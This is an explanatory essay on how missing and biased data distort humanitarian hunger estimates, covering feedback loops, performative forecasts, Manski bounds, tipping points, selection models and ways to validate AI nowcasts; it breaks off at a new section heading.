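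The stakes are higher when no planner is involved. Lentz and Maxwell (2022) note that acting early costs less than responding late, yet governments and agencies often act long after people have begun to suffer. Some funders therefore agree in advance to release money when an indicator crosses a set level. The usual concern about these triggers is basis risk, a term Thompson and Gibbins (2026) use for the possibility that events differ from an uncertain forecast, so that money is released when no disaster occurs or withheld when one does. Weather forecasts are at least available, however uncertain they are, whereas the data behind a crisis indicator may be missing.

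Suppose a fund pays a district $1 million if the price of maize rises by more than 50%. A siege closes the market, so there is no price to record. In most programming languages, checking whether a missing number is greater than 50 does not return "true", so the fund pays nothing. Nobody decided to refuse the money, and the fund's records would look the same as in a year when maize was cheap.

The fund could pay by default whenever the price is missing. If an early payment of $1 million saves $2.5 million in later relief when a crisis is coming, and nothing otherwise, paying by default is worthwhile if at least 40% of missing prices come with a crisis. In the earlier example of an authority that refuses access, the share was 60% or 33%, depending on how many calm districts it also closed, so paying by default makes sense only at 60%. Paying by default would also reward an authority for withholding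 prices. A safer rule might treat a missing price as a separate outcome that requires named people to meet within a few days and decide whether to pay.

Some crisis funding already depends on this kind of data. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that regular monitoring supported the first activation of Somalia's National Preparedness Plan, in February 2026. The activation released $50 million from a World Bank crisis fund, with further grants from the Bank and the European Union. The post warns that weaker data make the thresholds that trigger such plans harder to set and monitor.

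### Two districts and 120 enumerators

Allocation can also preserve an error that began by accident. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 people in need, and an agency has 120 enumerators who each register 100 of these people in a season. For no good reason, 80 enumerators start in the first district and 40 in the second. They register 8,000 people in the first and 4,000 in the second, so the first appears to be twice as badly off.

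If the agency assigns next season's enumerators in proportion to these records, it will again send 80 and 40, and they will again record 8,000 and 4,000 people, which will seem to confirm the earlier counts. If the agency also distributes food according to the records, it will reach 80% of the people in need in the first district and 40% in the second.

An agency that is short of money may concentrate on the places that look worst. Suppose it allocates enumerators in proportion to the square of each place's record count. The square of 8,000 is four times the square of 4,000, so the place with 8,000 records would next get 96 enumerators and the place with 4,000 would get 24.

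| Season | In proportion to records | By the square of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 and 40 | 80 and 40 |
| 2 | 80 and 40 | 96 and 24 |
| 3 | 80 and 40 | 113 and 7 |
| 4 | 80 and 40 | 119 and 1 |

In the third season, 13 enumerators in the first district have nobody left to register, while more than 9,000 people in the second are still missing from the records.

The agency could find the mistake by dividing each district's records by the number of enumerators it sent there. Both districts produce 100 records per enumerator, so they probably have similar needs. This works only if the agency tracks how many enumerators it sends and keeps sending some to both districts.

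Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that chance and small differences between areas make this kind of loop worse. In their model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of recorded crimes, and each crime the officer sees is added to the record. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the officer never learns this. When each area starts with one recorded crime, its long-run share of visits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the visits.

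Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not the officer is there. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first area's fair share of visits is 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that area 46.4% if residents' reports carry half the weight in the data, 37.6% if they carry a tenth, and 9% if they carry a hundredth. Even a modest independent source therefore prevents the worst outcome as long as residents of both areas report crimes at the same rate, but people in Hillside and Harbour reported at different rates.

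Representative hunger surveys are less exposed to this loop because they measure a share. If 30% of a district is hungry, 400 or 800 interviews will both give about 30%. The loop mainly affects counts of people someone had to find, such as registered displaced families or children admitted to a feeding centre. Surveys become vulnerable when a sample gets too small to support an estimate or an agency stops visiting a district.

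Donors also don't follow the numbers as closely as the agency in the example. According to another post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Palestine and Yemen both received around $2 billion a year more in 2017–2022 than their numbers of hungry people would predict, while many other countries received much less than predicted. Politics and media attention can also create a separate feedback loop. Maria Haas, a researcher at Maastricht University, warns that if data cluster where journalists and donor-funded projects have been, a model may learn to associate urgency with past visibility instead of need.

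### When a forecast changes the outcome

When people act on a model's prediction, their actions change the data the model later receives. For example, an agency might send enumerators, which changes what it records, or food, which changes the conditions being recorded. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls this performativity. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model.

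A stable model can still be wrong. The split of 80 to 40 enumerators is stable under proportional allocation, but so are 70 to 50 and 90 to 30. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the smallest possible error once its effect on the data is included. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

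A famine forecast that brings food tends to defeat itself. Suppose 30% of a district would be in Phase 3 or worse without aid, and each percentage point in the forecast brings enough food to lower the true figure by half a point:

outcome = 30 − 0.5 × forecast

A first forecast that 30% of people will be in crisis brings enough food to reduce the share to 15%. The developer retrains the model on that outcome, and it now predicts 15%. Less food arrives, and 22.5% of people are in crisis. The next forecasts are 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, settling at 20%. The forecast is then right every year, but only because aid follows it. If a donor mistakes 20% for the need without aid and cuts the food, 30% of people will be in crisis. If the aid response were twice as strong, the forecasts would never settle. A forecast of 30% would bring enough food to end the crisis, the next year's forecast would be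 zero, no food would arrive, and 30% of people would be in crisis again.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to use two rounds of retraining to recover the hidden figure, the level of need without aid. The forecasts of 30%, 15% and 22.5% change by −15 points and then by +7.5. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.5, which means that each point of forecast need lowers the outcome by half a point. Adding that reduction back to the second forecast gives a need without aid of 15 + 0.5 × 30 = 30%. Hardt also shows that this calculation fails if underlying conditions change between rounds. In a war they usually do, and the outcome may also go unrecorded.

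When agencies act on a correct warning and prevent the crisis, the warning can look like a false alarm in the data. Suppose a model issues 100 alerts, 80 of which would be followed by a crisis if nobody acted. Agencies act on half of the alerts, chosen at random, and prevent 24 of the 40 crises in that half. The record now shows 56 crises after 100 alerts. A developer who doesn't know that agencies acted will count 44 false alarms, including the 24 alerts that led agencies to prevent a crisis, and may tune the model to raise fewer alerts.

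Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action evidence pitfalls and what to do about them* advises against judging early aid only by comparing the same people before and after. If their health stays the same through a drought, the aid may have worked even though the comparison shows no change. It recommends adding a comparison group of similar people who face the same hazard and get all the usual relief, but no early aid. Without such a group, developers can at least record where and when aid was given, so that a prevented crisis doesn't enter the training data as an ordinary quiet month.

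### Less aid and less measurement

In 2025 and 2026, funding cuts reduced both aid and data collection. WFP's interviews fell from 1.1 million to 800,000, and FAO and WFP report that FAO's household interviews fell by about 31%, from 170,000 to 118,000. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, which WFP's director of food security analysis, Jean-Martin Bauer, co-wrote, reports that to save money, WFP offices cut household surveys from two rounds a year to one, used smaller samples, and stopped monitoring some areas they thought were less vulnerable. The number of offices doing real-time monitoring fell from 35 in 2022 to 18 in 2025. All of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year, roughly 0.5% of the value of the food aid that IPC assessments help to allocate.

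By early 2026, UNHCR and IOM had cut their data-related staff by around 40%, according to the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026*. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, had cut its information staff in the field by about a quarter. In some places, agencies disbanded networks of enumerators and local informants that had taken years to build. IOM expected to collect data in only four or five locations in Somalia, after covering the whole country in 2024. A preliminary World Bank figure for West and Central Africa, where only two of 18 countries had new data in March 2026, is consistent with this decline in data collection.

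Across 22 humanitarian operations, 68% of the data that OCHA's data centre looks for were available and up to date at the end of 2025, down from 74% a year earlier. The centre calls this decrease marginal relative to the size of the cuts, and credits agencies with concentrating on the most severe crises. That was probably the best use of a shrinking budget. But agencies judge severity from existing data, so an agency that follows this rule risks repeating the example of the two districts. The 68% figure also may not reflect cuts to the size of surveys, because it counts datasets, and a survey with half as many interviews can still count as one.

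FAO and WFP report that hunger analyses covered about 40% fewer people in Zambia in 2026 than in 2025, 17% fewer in Malawi and 10% fewer in Nigeria. The World Bank estimates that in 2025 about 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis-affected areas (13%) were in countries without usable data. The estimate comes partly from a model because nobody counted these people.

FAO and the World Food Programme (WFP) have no 2026 hunger figures for refugees in Chad. In September, WFP's *Sudan fallout* (2026) reported that the agency was scaling back food for people displaced by conflict in Sudan, Chad and South Sudan. If hunger among refugees in Chad rises as a result, the evidence needed to justify restoring the food may not exist.

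### Can AI replace the surveys?

Budgets are unlikely to recover soon, so some people hope AI can do the work more cheaply. Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) warn in their *Nature Food* commentary, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, that uncritical use of AI could cause costly and dangerous mistakes. They recommend AI for tasks with plentiful data, such as forecasting rain and mapping crops from satellites. Where data are irregular, they would use it to gather and organise information, and have an analyst review every forecast before publication. They also want independent auditors to accredit the models, according to WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*.

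In East Africa in 2022, some households were in the most severe phase of hunger, but the statistically representative data did not capture this, according to the University of Maryland. Analysts recognised that the Household Hunger Scale, a short set of questions about going without food, was inadequate. They also looked at reports of household debt, livestock sales and how thin the animals were, and identified the crisis early. Weston Anderson, who works at the university, says that without human expertise the crisis would have come to light much later.

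The case is good evidence against relying on one indicator, but weaker evidence about AI, because nobody reports giving a model the same information. Today's language models might connect debts, livestock sales and thin animals quite well, but only if somebody has visited the herders and recorded the condition of their animals. Having fewer field staff would therefore weaken analyses by both people and models.

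Satellites don't always fill the gap. FEWS NET tried to track herds in East Africa with images taken at noon, when cattle shelter from the sun under trees. Button reports that the images showed no cattle. Unless someone who knew the region's cattle explained the error, a model trained on these images could have indicated that the herds had died or moved away. FEWS NET has a stake in this warning, since AI might replace its analysts. But Anderson's 14 co-authors also include Liu and Machefer, whose teams built two of the hunger models described earlier, so the warning doesn't come only from people who distrust such models.

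Supporters of modernisation can point to practical successes. The Center for Global Development reports that WFP used mobile phone data in one sudden emergency to locate 70,000 newly displaced people and bring them food. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, a method that WFP developed with a Singaporean university produced detailed damage maps from free radar images. Curtis and colleagues describe a tool inside Kenya's drought agency that forecasts child malnutrition from rainfall, vegetation and the agency's own data. These tools can work fast, and they do not need household interviews for every new estimate.

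Claims about forecasting hunger are harder to judge. PreventionWeb describes a model that uses local news to predict food crises up to 12 months ahead in 37 countries, with 46% higher accuracy than existing systems. News could provide information that surveys don't ask for, but journalists, like surveyors, can't work freely in a besieged town. Food Tank's *Seeing the Signs* (2025) reports that a model used in Somalia and Yemen captures past crises with about 80% accuracy. According to the Center for Global Development, WFP and Google can forecast food consumption 30 days ahead with 95% accuracy. Because hunger often changes little in a month, each of these figures should be compared with the accuracy of a forecast that assumes no change.

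Bauer, who promotes several of these tools, still wants donors to protect the interviews. He calls them the foundation of efforts to predict food crises and writes that the best algorithms "can only be as good as the information they're given". The two camps therefore disagree less than the argument over replacing analysts suggests, and mainly over what to do when nobody will pay for a survey. Haas argues that a tool should be compared with whatever the agency would otherwise use, and that people are not inherently better at identifying needs. By that standard, a nowcast is worth having in a district that would otherwise have nothing. It becomes harmful if a donor decides that the district no longer needs a survey because it has a nowcast.

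Somalia may be an early test of how decisions and data gaps feed each other. The UN reports that WFP uses AI analysis of its partners' data there to position supplies before conditions deteriorate. Meanwhile, IOM has been planning to withdraw from most of the country's data collection.

### What a human check adds

Nearly everyone in this debate wants a person to review what the AI produces. Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* describes how this worked at Data Friendly Space, an organisation that uses a language model to summarise crises. After the Myanmar earthquake, government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reporting entered the system's analysis. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, which supports aid agencies there, flagged it during a manual review, and staff removed it. The system also cited a UNICEF document for information it had taken from a similar report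 about Cameroon. In another deployment it merged Gaza and the West Bank into a single account, which hid how much worse conditions in Gaza were.

People caught these errors, but Mahanta and Johnson warn that reviewers can misread confidence scores, rely too much on summaries and become "passive validators". Utkar writes that without clear information about a model's confidence, teams may either trust it too much or ignore it. Both articles are practitioner accounts, and neither measures how many errors reviewers miss. The risk is still plausible, because a hurried reader has little reason to check a fluent summary. An expert can recognise the error when a summary merges two places, but when it leaves out a district that sent no reports, the reviewer has to notice that the district is missing.

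Mahanta and Johnson suggest reviewing more closely when the stakes are higher, and most closely for anything that directs aid. A reviewer of a hunger estimate could also write down their own figure before seeing the model's, or be required to name one piece of evidence that did not pass through the model. If no such evidence exists, the reviewer's approval adds no information.

Approval can even make the model worse. Suppose a nowcast puts the far zone of the two-zone district at 16%, when the truth is 45%. An analyst who has nothing to compare the figure to approves it, it enters the official database, and the developer trains next year's model on it. The new model also gives 16%. If a fifth of the weight in each round of training came from fresh interviews behind the front line, the error would shrink by a fifth every time, from 29 points to under ten after five rounds. Hardt proves more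 generally that retraining can recover even a weak signal that doesn't depend on the model, if the developer controls the model's influence on its own data. Without interviews there is no such signal, and the estimate stays at 16% however often the developer retrains.

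## What incomplete data can still prove

A better algorithm trained on the same data would not correct the model's estimate of 16% for the far zone of the two-zone district.

### Two districts with the same data

Imagine two versions of the district. In both, survey teams find 16% of the 60,000 people in the near zone in Phase 3 or worse, and every other recorded figure is also identical. In one version, 16% of the 40,000 people behind the front line are in Phase 3 or worse. In the other, 45% are. The argument that no algorithm can tell the two apart has three premises:

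1. An algorithm's output depends only on the data it receives and perhaps on some random numbers.
2. Both versions of the district produce the same data.
3. The correct figure for the whole district is 16% in one version and 27.6% in the other.

The first two premises imply that the algorithm gives the same estimate in both versions. The third implies that this estimate is wrong in at least one of them by at least 5.8 percentage points, half the distance between the two answers. More interviews in the near zone would not help, because they would also be the same in both versions.

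The argument applies to missing data in general. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) describes a construction by Molenberghs and colleagues which implies that, whatever process caused the gaps, some process in which data are missing at random would have produced exactly the same recorded data. The recorded data alone can therefore never refute the assumption that data are missing at random. A check can still seem to support it, and *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) warns that some things that look testable are not. If a developer fills in the far zone at 16% and then tests whether the two zones differ, the test will find no difference, because the developer put none there.

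To choose between the two versions, an analyst must either find data that would differ between them, such as independent traces of hunger behind the front line, or make an assumption that excludes one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that AI of the current kind will do better than people at finding credible assumptions, partly because machine learning researchers usually fill gaps as if data were missing at random. This criticism of current practice doesn't follow from the two-versions argument. A language model trained on accounts of many sieges might judge what is plausible behind a front line as well as an analyst does. But it would be using information from outside the district's data, and somebody would have to check whether that information applies.

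### Manski's bounds

The data do exclude some answers. Let f be the share of people on record, r the share of them in Phase 3 or worse, and u the unknown share among everyone else. The share for the whole district is:

p = f × r + (1 − f) × u

In the district, p = 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × u. If nobody in the far zone is in Phase 3 or worse, p is 9.6%. If everybody is, p is 49.6%. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) points out that the width of the bounds equals the share of data that is missing. Here that share is 40%, so the bounds are 40 percentage points apart.

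The data don't make the middle of this range any more likely than the ends, so the bounds should not be read as a confidence interval. A larger sample would also barely narrow the range. A random sample of 1,000 people in the near zone would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which adds 1.4 points of uncertainty at each end. Interviewing everyone in the near zone would remove that uncertainty, but the range would still be 40 points wide.

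An official who insists on a single number could use the midpoint, 29.6%, which can be wrong by at most 20 points, while the usual estimate of 16% can be wrong by up to 33.6. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that pollsters report a margin that covers missing answers as well as sampling error. By their formula, the midpoint estimate from 1,000 interviews has a total margin of 20.02 points, and 10,000 interviews would reduce it only to 20.00.

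The bounds can prove that a district is in crisis without any assumption about the far zone. If a third of the near zone were in Phase 3 or worse, those 20,000 people would be enough to put the district in Phase 3. But no survey of the near zone could rule out Phase 3, because the 40,000 people behind the front line could put the district there by themselves. Incomplete data can't rule out Phase 3 when more than a fifth of a district's population is missing.

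These calculations assume that the recorded answers are true. When Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) calculated bounds on poverty rates in ten European countries, they also allowed for a limited share of people being wrongly classified as poor or not poor. If the near zone's figure could be five points too high or too low, the district's range would widen to 6.6–52.6%.

### If the unreachable are at least as badly off

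The range narrows if we assume that people in the far zone are at least as badly off as those in the near zone. Then u is at least 16%, and the district's share is between 16% and 49.6%. Under this assumption, an analyst can say that at least 16,000 people need urgent help, instead of at least 9,600.

The assumption was probably right in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016. FEWS NET's *Nutrition situation in Borno and Yobe states is extreme in several locations* (2016) reports that surveys and screenings found acute malnutrition rates of 20% to nearly 60% in places aid workers had only just been able to enter, compared with 8–20% in more accessible areas. FEWS NET warned that many of the screenings were not representative, but the difference is probably too large to come only from which children were measured.

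The assumption can fail if the people within reach have fled from the worst area. Suppose 15,000 people cross from the far zone into the near zone, and 14,000 of them are in Phase 3 or worse because the hungriest families left first. The near zone now has 23,600 people in need out of 75,000, or 31.5%. The far zone has 4,000 out of 25,000, or 16%. An analyst who assumes that those left behind are at least as badly off would put the district's share at 31.5% or more, but the true share is still 27.6%. In this case the analyst doesn't need the assumption, since the 23,600 people on record are enough to prove that the district is in Phase 3.

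Analysts often depend on evidence from people who have fled. Since 2019, the IPC's manual has had rules for areas with little or no access, and *New guidelines to enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* lists new arrivals, displacement camps and health centres among the sources of evidence. In north-eastern Nigeria, the Cadre Harmonisé Task Force on Inaccessible Areas (2023) reported acute malnutrition of 19.3% among new arrivals from such areas. Those who stayed behind could be worse off if only families with money and strength could leave, or better off if people left when their food ran out.

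The assumption is also doubtful where agencies choose to survey the places that look worst. For example, the Nigerian states that WFP left out of its phone surveys had seemed relatively stable.

### The tipping point

A planner may not need the district's exact share, only whether it reaches 20%. Setting p to 20% and solving for u gives:

u = (20% − 0.6 × 16%) / 0.4 = 26%

The district is in Phase 3 if at least 26% of the people behind the front line, or 10,400 of them, are in Phase 3 or worse. Medical statisticians call this kind of figure a tipping point. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* describes the method for patients who don't return questionnaires. The analyst assumes the missing patients are worse off, then increases the assumed difference until the conclusion changes.

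A model's estimate of 16% gives a planner nothing to question. With the tipping point, the planner can ask people with local knowledge whether a quarter of the people behind the front line could need urgent help. A trader or a nurse who recently left could not give an exact percentage, but if their accounts suggest that the share is somewhere between 40% and 60%, the planner knows enough to treat the district as Phase 3. Two analysts who disagree about the phase can also identify the source of their disagreement.

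The tipping point also separates districts that look alike on a map. All four districts below have a recorded share of 16%:

| Share of people on record | Lowest and highest possible share | Share of unrecorded people in need that would mean Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.2–20.2% | 96% |
| 80% | 12.8–32.8% | 36% |
| 60% | 9.6–49.6% | 26% |
| 30% | 4.8–74.8% | 21.7% |

In the first district, nearly all the unrecorded people would have to be in need for the Phase 2 classification to be wrong, so the planner can fairly safely keep it. In the last district, the classification would be wrong if the unrecorded people were only slightly worse off than the recorded ones.

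A tipping point does not show how likely the missing data are to reach it. An analyst under pressure can still call 26% implausible without evidence, but has to do so openly, whereas an analyst who chooses a model that assumes 16% makes the same judgement without anyone noticing.

### Making the gap explicit

Sensitivity analysis extends this to the whole range of possible differences. Let δ be the gap between the unrecorded and the recorded share, so that u = r + δ. The formula for the district becomes:

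p = r + (1 − f) × δ = 16% + 0.4 × δ

A gap of zero gives the usual estimate of 16%, a gap of ten points gives the tipping point, and the true gap of 29 points gives 27.6%. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* stresses that δ is an assumption and does not come from the data.

The gap can differ between groups. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* describes a tuberculosis and HIV survey in which researchers let the gap for people without an HIV test result depend on the status they had reported. An analyst of the district could likewise assume a larger gap for a besieged town than for the farmland around it.

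Evidence for a plausible gap has to come from elsewhere. The malnutrition figures from Borno and Yobe suggest that it can be large, but malnutrition and the share in Phase 3 or worse are different measures, so nobody can simply copy the gap from one to the other. An analyst might settle for a range, say five to 30 points. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds:

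| Assumption about the far zone | Share of the district in Phase 3 or worse |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6–49.6% |
| At least as badly off as the near zone | 16–49.6% |
| Between 5 and 30 points worse off | 18–28% |
| The same as the near zone | 16% |

Only the last row excludes the true figure. Manski calls the trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, because conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

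Some analysts also assign a probability to each possible gap, which yields a single estimate with a margin of error. Policymakers may find this easier to use. Dominitz and Manski object that there is usually little basis for choosing the probabilities. If every gap from zero to 30 points were equally likely, for example, the district would have a two-in-three chance of being in Phase 3, but if the range were zero to 15 points, the chance would be one in three.

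### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman published a method in 1979 that estimates the gap instead of assuming it. In a version for yes-or-no outcomes, the model has two equations:

recorded if a + bX + cZ + s > 0

in need if d + eX + t > 0

X again stands for what is on record for everyone, such as location. The term s stands for everything else that affects whether a person is recorded, and t for everything else that affects whether they are in need. If s and t are negatively correlated, people in need are less likely to be on record than similar people who are not in need. A computer estimates this correlation along with the other numbers.

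To do this credibly, the model needs Z, a variable that affects whether people are recorded but not whether they are hungry. Suppose an agency randomly divides phone numbers into two groups and calls each number in the first group up to twice and each number in the second up to ten times. In the first group, 40% answer, and 20% of those are hungry. In the second, 60% answer, and 24% of those are hungry. The extra calls reach another 20% of people, and 32% of them are hungry, so people who are harder to reach seem to be worse off. The model extends this pattern to the 40% who never answer.

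The number of calls is a plausible Z, because calling a household more often doesn't change what it ate last week. Distance from the front line is an implausible Z, because it affects whether food arrives as well as whether a survey team does.

McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018) used this approach in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* to study HIV in a rural part of South Africa, where only 45% of women agreed to a test in 2010. Late in that year's survey, interviewers gave some households food vouchers worth 50 rand, and women in those households were more likely to agree to a test. Interviewers did not distribute the vouchers at random, but receiving one had little relation to people's characteristics once the researchers accounted for the month.

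| Method | Women with HIV |
|---|---|
| Only women who took the test | 27% |
| Filling in the rest as missing at random | 28% |
| Selection models | 33–39% |
| Bounds without assumptions, including sampling error | 12–68% |

The selection models suggest that women with HIV were more likely to refuse the test. The models' results also depend on how they link s and t. With the voucher as Z, the standard normal distribution gave 33%, and a form that fitted the data better gave 39%. McGovern and colleagues got similar results when they used the interviewer's identity as Z, which is reassuring, but nobody knows the true rate.

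A food voucher can't change anyone's HIV status, but it would be a riskier choice for a hunger survey because it could lead people to exaggerate their hunger in the hope of more food.

No choice of Z can fix the estimate for the two-zone district. Extra calls or vouchers provide information only about the people they bring into the survey, and nothing the agency varied brought in anyone from behind the front line. A selection model would apply a pattern found among reluctant households in the near zone to people under siege. Dominitz and Manski think doubts about selection models are justified, but they add that these doubts are no reason to prefer the assumption that data are missing at random.

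*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) narrows the bounds with a different kind of extra variable. The variable must be related to the missing answer but, among people with the same true answer, unrelated to whether that answer is missing. In the paper's experiments, language models scored customer service chats, including those of customers who had left no rating. Using these scores made the bounds on the average rating about 89% narrower. For hunger, an AI score based on the brightness of night lights would probably not qualify. A siege can cut a town's power and also keep survey teams out, so a besieged town could look darker than an equally hungry town that teams can reach.

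### Acting on a wide range

The oldest objection to bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped develop an early version of the method in 1954 and dismissed it for this reason in 1977. A planner could fairly complain that a range of 9.6% to 49.6% doesn't help them decide whether to send food.

The answer depends on what each mistake would cost. *The Economics of Early Response and Resilience* estimates that, for every early response to a real crisis, agencies could also respond to between two and six crises that never come before they had spent as much as on a single late response. If an early response costs $1 million, a late one therefore costs $3–7 million. With a figure of $5 million, the choice looks like this:

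| Choice | Cost if there is no crisis | Cost if there is a crisis | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond early | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Wait | Nothing | $5 million | $4 million |

Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. The planner doesn't know which column is true, but can choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is to respond early. Manski calls this rule minimax regret. An official willing to put a probability on a crisis would respond early if it were above 20%. Across the study's whole range, that threshold varies from 14% to 33%.

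The agency can also send only part of the early aid. If it sends 80% and the costs change in proportion, the regret is at most $0.8 million, whether or not there is a crisis. Manski recommends considering such splits because they limit the damage from either mistake.

These sums leave out deaths. The 2011 famine in Somalia killed more than a quarter of a million people, according to Oxfam and Save the Children's *Dangerous Delay 2*. Counting lives as well as money strengthens the case for acting early.

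When the budget is limited, a false alarm can use up food that another district needs. Suppose an agency can supply only one of two districts with 100,000 people each. A complete survey of the first found 24,000 people in need. In the second, only the near zone was surveyed, and between 16,000 and 49,600 people are in need if the far zone is at least as badly off. An agency that wants to maximize the number of people it is sure to help will choose the first district, because 24,000 is more than 16,000. An agency that follows minimax regret, which minimizes the worst possible shortfall from the better choice, will choose the second. At worst, it would then help 8,000 fewer people than it could have, whereas choosing the first could mean helping 25,600 fewer. Manski accepts that no single rule is best for such cases, so the agency has to decide which mistake it most wants to avoid.

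It also has to consider whether food can cross the front line. If not, food sent to the second district would help only the 9,600 people in need in the near zone, and the high upper bound would be a reason to negotiate access or store food nearby.

The people who decide may not bear these losses. The London think tank Chatham House argues that officials have little to gain from averting a crisis and do not feel accountable for failing to prevent one. An official who expects blame for $1 million of unneeded food but none for a late response has less to regret by waiting, and can use a wide range as an excuse to wait. An agency could make that excuse harder to use by requiring anyone who chooses to wait to explain in writing why they think fewer than 26% of the people behind the front line need urgent help.

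## Testing a model with only the data it has

An agency often has to decide whether to trust a hunger model before anyone can collect new data. Its staff can still test the model with the data they have, and some of these tests reveal weaknesses that an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show.

### Hiding places that resemble the missing ones

A hold-out test is most useful when the hidden data resemble the data that are really missing. Suppose a developer has surveys from 100 districts and needs estimates for 20 others that are too dangerous to enter. If the developer hides 20 surveyed districts at random, most of them will be calm, and the average error might be four percentage points. A better test sorts the surveyed districts by how dangerous they are, trains the model on the safer ones and tests it on the next most dangerous:

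| Training districts | Test districts | Model's average estimate | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 safest | Next 20 | 17% | 19% |
| 60 safest | Next 20 | 19% | 24% |
| 80 safest | 20 most dangerous | 22% | 31% |

The model's estimates are too low by two, five and then nine points. The 20 closed districts are even more dangerous, so the developer should expect a larger error there. That assumes the pattern continues beyond the last surveyed district, which the test cannot confirm.

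Developers can sort districts by travel time or refused permits in the same way. They can also imitate delays in the data. If the newest survey from a closed district is eight months old, they should hide the test districts' last eight months of surveys from the model, including any it uses as inputs.

Studies of environmental maps show that a model's score can depend heavily on which places are hidden from it during training. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a model of forest biomass in central Africa whose R² ranged from 0.53 to 0.14, depending on the test. For a global map of soil worms, R² was 0.46 when researchers hid random points and 0.19 when they hid points far from the training data. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) hides one province of Sri Lanka at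 a time to keep close neighbours of the test locations out of the training data.

Hiding whole regions can also make a model look worse than it is. If the unsurveyed places are scattered among surveyed ones, the model never has to predict a whole region without nearby data. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend measuring how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, then choosing test groups that are about as far from their own training data. In simulations of Amazon forest biomass, this method gave reliable error estimates except when the model had to predict an entirely new region, where it underestimated the error.

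*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) gives more weight to test results from places that resemble those the model must predict. This works only if some of the surveyed places resemble them. If no survey team has ever worked in a besieged town, there are no data from such towns to withhold for testing or to weight more heavily.

### Finding where the model has to extrapolate

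A developer can measure how much unsurveyed districts differ from surveyed ones by training a second model to tell them apart. This classifier uses the same inputs as the hunger model and predicts whether a district has a survey. The developer then tests it on new pairs of districts, one surveyed and one not. If the classifier identifies the unsurveyed district in only half of the pairs, it does no better than chance. If it is right in 95 of 100 pairs, the two groups have little in common, and the hunger model has few relevant examples to learn from.

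In the hold-out test, the developer should also sort districts by the input the classifier relies on most, such as attacks on roads.

A classifier that cannot tell the groups apart offers limited reassurance, because it compares only inputs. Two districts can have the same rainfall and prices but very different levels of hunger. The inputs may also match only because someone filled in missing values. In the two-zone district, using the near zone's prices for the far zone keeps the classifier from detecting the siege. A column marking filled-in values would help, if whoever filled them in kept a record.

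The geoscientists Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a way in 2021 to map where a model's test results apply. They call this the area of applicability. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) uses it for forests in the Carpathian Mountains. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put all inputs on a common scale, and give more weight to those that matter more in the model.
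2. For each place on the map, find the most similar training place and measure the distance between their inputs. Divide it by the average distance between training places to get a dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for each training place, comparing it only with training places outside its own test group.
4. Take the highest of these values, ignoring outliers, as the cut-off. Places above it are outside the area of applicability.

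Suppose price rises are the only input, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The largest rise in the training data is 60%, and the rise in the far zone, behind the front line, is 150%. The difference is 90 points, or 4.5 standard deviations. If training districts are 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, the index is about 4.1, well above the cut-off of 0.6. But if the developer fills in the far zone's missing figure with the near zone's 30%, which is common in the training data, the index drops to about zero and predictions for the far zone appear safe.

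The weights can also cause the index to miss a siege. The models of Machefer and colleagues gave little weight to conflict events, so an index based on similar models would rate a district with extreme violence as familiar if its prices and rainfall were ordinary.

Where data exist, developers can check how well the index predicts the model's errors. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates trade at ports from satellite images, did this for US ports. The rank correlation between the index and the model's error averaged only about 0.25, where zero means no relation and one a perfect match. The study then applied the model to 35 Russian ports without statistics. None was more dissimilar than the most dissimilar US port, but 33 were in the most dissimilar quarter of the US range. A map with a yes-or-no cut-off could make all 35 look equally safe to predict.

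### Letting a model decline to answer

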